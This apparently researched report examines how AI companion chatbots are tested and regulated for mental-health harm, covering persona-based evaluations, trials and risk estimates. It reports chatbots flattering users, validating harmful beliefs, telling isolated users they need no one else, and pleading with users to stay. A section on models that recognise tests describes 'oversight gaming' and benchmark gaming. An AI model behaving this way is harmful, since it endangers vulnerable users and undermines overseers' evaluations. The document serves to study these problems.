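A model can behave differently inside a finished product, where the company adds its own instructions, characters and memory. A regulator would therefore want to test the app itself. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika this way in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They created nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, often with hostile views of women). A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible profiles.

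Each persona first had a getting-to-know-you conversation with Replika, because companion apps can treat new accounts differently. It then went through its share of 25 risky scenarios, with up to 15 turns in each. A separate model checked every message before it was sent and returned it for rewriting if it was out of character or off topic.

Juneja and Lomidze collected 1,674 exchanges and classed 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies as harmful. The rate varied widely by scenario. No replies were harmful when a persona described active suicidal thoughts, but 62.5 per cent of replies were harmful when a persona with an eating disorder talked about making up for having eaten. When a depressed persona was withdrawing from other people, 46.9 per cent were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each scenario percentage is based on only about 30 replies, because scenarios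 like these were given to just one or two personas. The same method gave a harmful rate of 35.7 per cent on Character.AI.

About 91 per cent of Replika's replies supported or mirrored the user, and hostility rarely caused the harm. When a persona announced a risky plan, 71.8 per cent of Replika's supportive replies were harmful.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose chatbots. Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published it in October 2026 with a co-author from the research group FAR.AI. They used only the public versions of the products, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Six personas were either having suicidal thoughts or actively planning suicide. A model judge recorded a "red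 flag" for each instance of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including validating harmful beliefs and displacing human contact.

Replika and three Character.AI characters averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. The share of their conversations with at least five flags ranged from 76.7 per cent for Replika to 92.5 per cent for a Character.AI "Therapist". But the type of product did not fully predict the result. Grok 4.3, a general-purpose chatbot, reached 82.5 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 10.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

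Grok recognised the crisis in 85 per cent of its conversations but still produced many harmful replies. The companion apps' replies were often non-judgemental but seldom referred anyone to a crisis service. A test that rewarded a chatbot for detecting distress or sounding kind would have missed many of these failures.

### From failures per reply to failures per conversation

Even a low failure rate per reply can mean that many conversations contain a bad reply. Suppose a chatbot responds badly in 3 per cent of its replies, and each reply's chance of being bad does not depend on the others. The chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are acceptable is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so about 46 per cent of such conversations would contain at least one bad reply.

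If *p* is the failure rate per reply and *n* is the number of replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per reply | 20 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 46% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who talks to a companion every night could receive a thousand replies within weeks.

However, the independence assumption is probably wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 red flags per conversation in the Singapore study, or 0.07 per reply. If the flags had occurred independently across replies, about 77 per cent of its conversations would have had at least one. Only 46.7 per cent did, and those conversations averaged three flags.

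Some of this clustering may come from single replies with several flags. If Claude's flags had always come in pairs, the expected share would fall to 51 per cent, close to the actual figure. For GPT-5.5, which averaged 2.1 flags, the same assumption gives 66 per cent, still well above the actual 48.3 per cent. Bad replies therefore probably cluster in particular conversations.

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it responds to, so once it has endorsed a suspicion it may be more likely to do so again. Some users also give it many more chances to respond harmfully than others do, and the danger changes as the conversation develops. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, found that GPT-4o averaged 8.41 out of 10 for detecting crises across 14 scenarios, but scored only 3.6 in the early part of a conversation about self-harm by a minor.

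At a given failure rate per reply, fewer people encounter a failure when failures cluster in the same conversations, but those who do encounter more of them. Testers should therefore report how many conversations contain any failure, how many contain several, and when the failures occur, because an average per reply shows none of these.

### What developers measure

OpenAI began publishing scores for two relevant tests in October 2025. One covers emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The other covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an October update raised the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976 and the mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926, where higher is better. (A system card is a developer's description of a model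 and its tests.) OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use and that the tests might change.

OpenAI then added both tests to its standard pre-release checks. A developer should repeat them for every new model because scores can fall from one version to the next. The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, published the next month, reports that the new everyday version, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.945 for emotional reliance and 0.883 for mental health, down from 0.986 and 0.944 for the version it replaced. Scores from different documents are not safe to compare, since the same card gives the August version 0.688 for emotional reliance, while the addendum gave what appears to be the same version 0.507.

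OpenAI's more recent documents suggest a wider range of tests. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists mental health among the safety evaluations for that release. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in serious cases where the danger comes from the context and not from an explicit request. These cases are closer to the problem that Peart and colleagues studied.

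Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its standard tests. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on its own website. In September, it found that these instructions also improved the behaviour of a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Another company that builds a companion app on the same model would not automatically benefit from these instructions, so it would have to test its own product.

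In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The framework's threshold for manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A companion app that pleads with users at bedtime would fall far below this threshold, and it could do so without anyone misusing it.

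The company's method is more useful here than its threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how readily a model used manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from whether people changed their minds or behaviour (efficacy). De Freitas and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction in their work on farewells. Google DeepMind (2026) uses the tests on its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

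All of these developers chose their own tests and marked their own results. In *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, Clegg (2025) quotes Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, who objects to letting developers "grade their own homework". Clegg also interviewed Joshua Au Yeung, who helped create psychosis-bench, a set of 16 simulated conversations about developing delusions. Au Yeung acknowledged that companies acting in bad faith could game such benchmarks. A regulator could make that harder by keeping some of its scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

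### Simulated users and model judges

Testers can either write the user's messages in advance or have a model improvise them. A script gives every chatbot the same messages, but the scripted user cannot respond to what the chatbot says. In the study by Peart and colleagues, for example, a chatbot that asks how the user is feeling receives another question about the task. A model playing the user can answer, but the user's messages then depend partly on which model is used.

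Test results may depend only slightly on which model plays the user. In *FIGS*, each chatbot's sycophancy rate stayed about the same whichever of three models played the user. But all three were language models, and they might misrepresent how people talk in similar ways. Juneja and Lomidze had their personas complete standard psychiatric questionnaires, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. This shows that a model can fill in a questionnaire as a depressed person might, which is easier than talking like one for an hour.

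A better check is to compare simulated users with real ones. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has a simulator take over the user's side partway through 150 real conversations, then compares its messages with what the person wrote next. The researchers score wording, style and reactions to the chatbot separately, because a simulator can sound like the user without behaving like them.

A 20-turn simulation does not reproduce months of use. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 experienced users of companion apps for two weeks, and in the first week they chatted on a platform built for the study. The timing and duration of risky content were less predictable among people who started with more depression, loneliness or anxiety. A test before release could easily miss that content.

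Model judges make mistakes too, and a high accuracy figure can mislead. Juneja and Lomidze's judge agreed with human labels of harm 86.8 per cent of the time. But if about 15 per cent of replies were harmful, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. Peart and colleagues used a stricter measure, which corrects for chance agreement, and their judge scored 0.93 out of 1 on a sample of 80 replies. In the Singapore study, six outside experts reviewed the red-flag definitions, but their review did not test whether the judge applied them correctly.

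Tone can also mislead a model judge. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording shifted model judges' preferences about safety by up to 98 per cent. A developer that trained a chatbot to satisfy such a judge might end up with one that apologises but still agrees with a user's delusion. Testers can reduce the problem by using model judges from several companies and having clinicians read the disputed cases.

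### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot may behave better if clues in the conversation reveal that it is being tested. Simulated users provide many such clues. Their troubles often worsen at a predictable pace, and almost every message may contain a symptom.

A model may score well on a test of emotional reliance only because it can infer what the tester wants. Developers already look for signs of this in their models' reasoning. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives examples of reasoning that it flagged as "oversight gaming" and others that it flagged only as "metagaming", which broadly means reasoning about the test or how it will be graded.

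Hiding a few worrying remarks among everyday questions, such as ones about pasta, also makes it harder for the model to recognise the test. A developer can also build tests from real conversations, with users' consent, and check whether the model behaves the same way in the tests as it did in real use. Outside testers usually can't access those conversations.

### Where warmth becomes a hazard

Many countries limit workplace noise to a certain number of decibels, but nobody has set a comparable limit for flattery, so test results depend heavily on where testers draw the line. In the Singapore study, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 46.7 per cent of its conversations under the strictest standard, which allowed no red flags, but only 10 per cent if five flags count as a failure. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71 per cent of the conversations where Peart and colleagues spread out the remarks,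 but it met the support workers' full standard in only 3 per cent.

Experts also do not always agree on the standard. The two support workers chose the same response in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the more lenient choice for the other three. Peart and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context.

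A chatbot's warmth is a poor guide to its safety. *CompanionBench* (2026) lists scoring that centres on warmth as one of three gaps in earlier benchmarks. Keeman and Keeman found almost identical empathy scores for GPT-4o and two later models, even though thousands of users protested in early 2026 that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. The later models were better at detecting crises but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. A developer could therefore make a chatbot safer in some respects without making it colder, although the protests suggest that users may still find it colder.

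Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor, but this can't show that the new model is safe, because the predecessor may have been harmful too. Comparison with people is more informative. Peart and colleagues cite research in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The human baseline is also imperfect, because people flatter each other and few of them talk to the same person every night for a year, as a chatbot user might.

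The threshold probably has to differ between behaviours. Users lose little if a chatbot never pleads with them to stay, and the companion app Flourish used no manipulative farewells in 200 goodbyes, so a limit near zero looks achievable. That result leaves some doubt, because an app that failed 1.5 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the same test. A limit near zero would be a mistake for validation, since people are often right and sometimes need to hear it. A tester could instead give the chatbot matched pairs of conversations, one where the user's suspicion is justified and one where it is not, and measure whether the chatbot responds differently.

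## Establishing whether exposure causes harm

Testing a chatbot before release can show that it sides with a lonely user in a family dispute, but not what happens to the user afterwards. To judge the risk, a regulator needs to know whether people exposed to more of this behaviour suffer more harm, and whether the chatbot causes it. Randomised trials have shown that chatbots can make people feel more attached to them and more certain of being in the right, but the evidence that chatbots cause mental illness still comes mostly from individual cases.

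### What each kind of study can show

A case report describes what happened to one person. If a man became paranoid during months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, and the log shows the chatbot agreeing with him, the report can suggest how that agreement might have led to his paranoia. But like the incident reports and chat logs that helped to identify the hazards, it can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm or how common such harm is.

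A survey also includes people who are doing well, so researchers can compare heavy users with light ones. If the heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have displaced their friends, or they may have turned to it because they already had few friends. Someone might also start using a chatbot out of loneliness and then see less of other people. A divorce or a move to a new city could have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Usage logs measure time spent more accurately than users remember it, but they don't solve this problem, because people still choose how much to use the product.

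A cohort study follows the same people over time, which helps to establish whether the chatbot use or the harm came first. A randomised trial can give stronger evidence of cause because it assigns people to different chatbots at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. But trials are usually short, and ethics committees would not allow researchers to encourage paranoia in participants for a year.

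Trials can also miss rare harm. Suppose 2,000 people complete a trial and none has a psychotic episode. The true rate could still be about 1 in 670, because at that rate about one in twenty trials of this size would have no cases. Among millions of users, that rate would mean thousands of episodes.

### Companion users and their well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48). The difference was larger among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. Overall, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so hours of use alone would be a poor measure of exposure.

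People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, which suggests that isolation sometimes came before chatbot use. The well-being score also included questions about loneliness and social support, so someone with few friends would tend to score lower whether or not they used a chatbot.

The researchers also collected 464,687 messages from 237 of the participants. Only 11.8 per cent of the whole sample had named companionship as their main reason for use, but 92.9 per cent of the 237 had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of these conversations were role-play. A study that relied on people's stated purpose would therefore classify many exposed users as unexposed.

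*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same team, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to be using it intensively, and more for companionship, a year later. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being, but continued intensive use was associated with it, mainly because those users spent less time with other people in person.

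This fits the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but doesn't prove it. The same survey measured continued use, time with people and final well-being, so unhappiness may instead have led people to stay at home and talk to the chatbot. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults had to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Four of the eleven authors were at OpenAI and the rest at the MIT Media Lab.

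The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one used a professional-sounding voice, and one used a more expressive voice. Some participants could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal topic each day, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

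Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The first three rows of the table compare conditions the researchers assigned. The last row shows a correlation with time spent using the chatbot, which participants largely chose. The figures are regression coefficients, and a minus sign means a lower score.

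| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned: professional voice instead of text | −0.04 | None reported | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Assigned: expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Assigned: personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | None reported | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Chosen: more time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

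People who used the expressive voice ended the trial less dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations left people lonelier but less dependent than freely chosen ones did. All of these effects were small.

The researchers adjusted the comparisons between conditions for time spent, which makes them slightly less reliable than comparisons based on random assignment alone. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. If the voice kept them talking, and longer conversations are harmful, the adjustment would hide part of the harm. When the researchers allowed the effect of each version to vary with daily use, heavier users of the professional voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavier users of text.

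People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The analysis adjusted for their starting scores, but it could not rule out the effect of later changes in their lives. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign people to, say, five minutes or an hour a day.

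Across all conditions, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain this, since the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Exposure was also low, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. By contrast, some of the people in Morrin and colleagues' case reports talked to chatbots for most of their waking hours.

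### Varying the strength of relationship-seeking

Toxicologists plot harm against dose to see whether more of a substance does more damage. The closest equivalent for chatbots is a 2025 experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted to befriend people. The experiment used a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait here was befriending behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had human experiences, and signs of interest in the user.

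Researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal (−1) through unaltered (0) to intensely friendly (+1). They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking level of about +0.5 and was lower for the friendliest version, which many people seem to have found excessive. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, fairly close to the peak. A rule that banned only extreme friendliness would therefore miss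 the versions that produced the most attachment.

Repeated exposure affected enjoyment and attachment differently. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was only four. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end of the study, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, about twice the share among people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly divided people between the two trials.

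Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found the pattern in 23 per cent of participants. Some people would fit it by chance, so the difference between versions is more informative. About one more person fitted the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more for every 11.

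None of this produced a measurable change in mental health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. This makes a large average effect over four weeks unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so political conversation may have helped a little where emotional conversation did not.

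The trial therefore supports a dose-response relationship for attachment but not for illness. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is also much milder than emotional dependence.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test a suspected hazard by taking it away rather than exposing people to more of it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

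Loneliness fell further in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average person in the two-week group would therefore be less lonely than about 54 per cent of the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

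Most participants had not been using AI for company. More than four-fifths used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that during the ban they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. A chatbot could apparently displace human contact just by being useful, without showing any of the four behaviours in the hazard register. A regulator that tested only for flattery and manipulation could therefore miss this effect.

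The relationship with dose was again complicated. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the ban, but those who used AI for more minutes a day did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, but early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their social lives. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, although the results were similar when the researchers corrected for this. People unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users.

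### Advice that takes the user's side

The clearest experimental evidence about sycophancy concerns disputes between people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people online had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the majority. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

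After discussing a real conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends was 28 and 21 per cent lower.

Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical did not change these results, and neither did telling people that a human had written it. Making a chatbot sound less friendly may therefore not solve the problem, and telling users they are talking to an AI would probably not help much. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

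Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, an omission that users may not notice.

The experiments measured intentions after a single exposure and did not check whether participants later apologised. In the imagined disputes, participants received either support or disagreement, and no group went without advice. Some of the difference may therefore have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because flattery made them less willing.

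Other research suggests that people do act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But it also cites evidence that people are less likely to adopt moral advice when the chatbot justifies it badly.

Repeated flattery may also change how people feel about each other. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people. Those who received uncritical affirmation from AI found later conversations with people more effortful and were less satisfied with their social lives. The title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states the same finding.

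### Evidence of benefits

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood during conversations more than the relationship-avoiding ones did, although the advantage shrank over the month. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, including one by De Freitas, who also led the audit of manipulative farewells. An app could comfort someone during a conversation and still pressure them when they try to leave.

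JCOTS lists studies in which depression and anxiety also fell, but notes that most were small and lasted only days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. In another survey, nearly 40 per cent of teenagers who used AI companions said they had used social skills they had practised with AI in their relationships with people. These self-reports may be accurate, but the teenagers' friends might have answered differently.

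Some trials find neither benefit nor harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

The apparent benefit also depends on what a chatbot replaces. A companion may help a housebound widow who would otherwise talk to nobody, but it could keep a student from spending the evening with friends. A trial that averages results across such users might find no effect, even if the chatbot helped some and harmed others.

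### The belief feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a process they call bidirectional belief amplification could explain the reported delusions. It might begin when someone tells a chatbot that a colleague is plotting against them. The chatbot, whose training rewarded agreement, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and writes back with more certainty. The stronger message makes the chatbot more likely to agree again. As the user grows closer to the chatbot, they may also see less of the people who would have disagreed.

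Researchers have tested parts of this process separately. Benchmarks show that many models validate users too readily, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that validation can make people more certain. Kirk and colleagues showed that a friendlier chatbot can increase attachment, and Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of each other when they stopped using AI. Dohnány and colleagues tested the full exchange, in which each side's messages influence the other's, but only in simulations where a language model played the user. They present these simulations as groundwork for controlled tests with people.

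An important open question is whether a person's certainty keeps growing over many conversations until it becomes a delusion. Feeling more justified in a quarrel is very different from psychosis. The role of attachment is also uncertain. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A chatbot might therefore persuade someone who sees it as intelligent but not conscious.

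The process could also affect some people much more than others. People with psychosis are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence, so a few agreeable replies might influence them more than most users. A trial of the general population could miss this. Researchers could study it more safely by offering people at risk a chatbot that gently questions their suspicions and comparing them with people who receive their usual care.

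### Comparison with research on job strain

The case for regulating stressful work rests mainly on observational research. In cohort studies of job strain, researchers ask employees about their work, then track who falls ill in the following years. Britain's Whitehall II study, for example, has followed about 10,000 civil servants since 1985.

Research on the long-term effects of bad jobs doesn't randomly assign people to them. As with research on loneliness and chatbots, this makes it hard to tell which came first, because someone who is already becoming depressed may describe an ordinary job as overwhelming. But the job studies follow people for a long time, and their outcomes include diagnosed illness. Research on chatbots has better evidence of cause and effect, but mostly over a few weeks and for outcomes such as attachment, loneliness and confidence. The survey of Character.AI users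 covered a year, but it included far fewer people than the job studies and no medical diagnoses.

Waiting for a chatbot equivalent of Whitehall II may not solve this. The same product can behave very differently after two years, as JCOTS points out, so a ten-year study could describe models that nobody uses any more. Zhao and colleagues add that it will become harder to find people who don't use AI to compare with those who do. Long studies would be more useful if they recorded not only which chatbot people used but also how it behaved, for example how often it validated a suspicion. Their findings might then still apply to a new model that behaved the same way.

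### Acting before there is proof

In August 2026, JCOTS concluded that there was little evidence of a causal link between chatbot design and emotional harm across the population. It attributed this to the newness of the technology and the many social and psychological factors involved. It still recommended legislation because of "the observable risks".

JCOTS bases much of its argument on social media, where years of research have not settled how much harm the products do. It cites a 2019 review that found only a small negative correlation between digital technology and teenagers' well-being, mostly in low-quality studies. The same researcher and her colleagues later advised the British government that extreme harm to some individual children still justified a response. Governments have regulated other unsafe products based on documented harm to individuals. JCOTS also argues that companies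 hold much of the data researchers need, so they can delay regulation by withholding it.

This argument is persuasive for measures that place little burden on users, such as making companies publish safety data or stopping chatbots from pleading with people who want to leave. It is weaker for broad restrictions on warmth or companionship, because the benefits are as uncertain as the harms. A few severe cases can justify precautions, but they aren't evidence of which precautions would work. JCOTS partly addresses this by recommending that legislators review the effects of any law they pass.

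A regulator could also collect better evidence while introducing a precaution. It could require a developer to give a safer version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users first, then compare the two groups' sleep and time with other people a month later.

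## Rating the risk and deciding how much effort is owed

Safety law applies before harm is proven, but a risk assessment must still estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. For chatbots, the severity is fairly clear, because the worst reported cases ended in a hospital admission or a suicide. The likelihood is much harder to estimate. OpenAI has published figures on how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress each week, but they do not show how many of those users are distressed because of ChatGPT.

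### Rare harm on a risk matrix

Many businesses rate risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Versions differ, but a typical one looks like this:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | High | High | Extreme |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
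| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

An activity rated low risk may need only routine supervision, while one rated extreme may have to stop until someone reduces the risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's flattery causes a severe psychotic episode in one user in 100,000 each year. Among the insurance broker's forty staff, this would happen about once in 2,500 years, so the broker would choose "rare" and get a medium rating. Among 800 million users, it would happen 8,000 times a year, so the developer would have to choose "almost certain" and get an extreme rating, even though each user faces the same danger in both cases.

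The individual risk helps someone decide whether to use the product. The total is a better guide to how much the developer should spend, since one change to the model protects everyone at once. But a total makes any popular product look dangerous, whereas a start-up with an identical model and 10,000 users would expect only one episode in ten years. An assessment should therefore give both ratings. It should also give the actual numbers, because the grid's highest cell is "almost certain" and "severe", so eight episodes a year and 8,000 get the same rating.

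Safe Work Australia asks businesses to assess psychosocial risks by looking at exposure rather than relying on a matrix, but average exposure can hide the heaviest users. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2 per cent of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That 2 per cent could be up to 20,000 people for every million teenage users.

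### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which credits Bloomberg. The last column of the table assumes the percentages have stayed the same.

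| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

That assumption may be wrong. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new percentages. One person can also show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

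The psychosis figure is especially sensitive to errors in the detection software. If the software wrongly flagged just one in 2,000 unaffected users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people flagged would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to find more of the real cases. The software will also miss some people, including those who never mention their symptoms. Because the figures cover a single week, the number of different people affected over a year is probably higher.

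Even perfect detection would only count people in distress, without showing whether ChatGPT caused it. Some people have psychosis or plan suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and many of them will be among ChatGPT's 800 million users. A few may have turned to it for help. The attachment figure is different, because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT if it did not exist. But attachment is not always harmful, and OpenAI's figure covers only potential signs of it.

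### How many cases the chatbot might account for

To estimate the chatbot's share of the 560,000 cases, an assessor has to compare the users with what would have happened to the same people without it. Suppose that a share *b* of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania anyway, and that using the chatbot multiplies this share by *r*. The observed share is then *rb*, and the excess due to the chatbot is *rb* − *b*, or (*r* − 1)*b*. Dividing the excess by the observed share gives the attributable fraction:

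(*r* − 1)*b* / *rb* = (*r* − 1) / *r*

The unknown *b* cancels out, so everything depends on *r*. No study has measured *r* for psychosis, and all the values below are assumptions.

| Assumed value of *r* | Attributable fraction | Cases out of 560,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Negative | About 29,000 prevented |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | About 27,000 caused |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | About 187,000 caused |

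The figure of 560,000 people is therefore compatible with a serious public health problem, no effect, or a modest benefit. The trials so far were too small to detect a change in psychosis, so they cannot rule out any of these. To have the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting an *r* of 1.5 at the 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need roughly 170,000 people in each group. Detecting an *r* of 1.05 would require nearly ten million in each group. Only a large developer could run a trial of that size.

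The formula also counts only additional cases, leaving out people who were already ill and got worse. Hospital records suggest this omission is large. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 about 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 of these cases, the chatbot appeared to have amplified existing symptoms. Only three fitted the category for previously healthy people in whom the chatbot had set off new symptoms.

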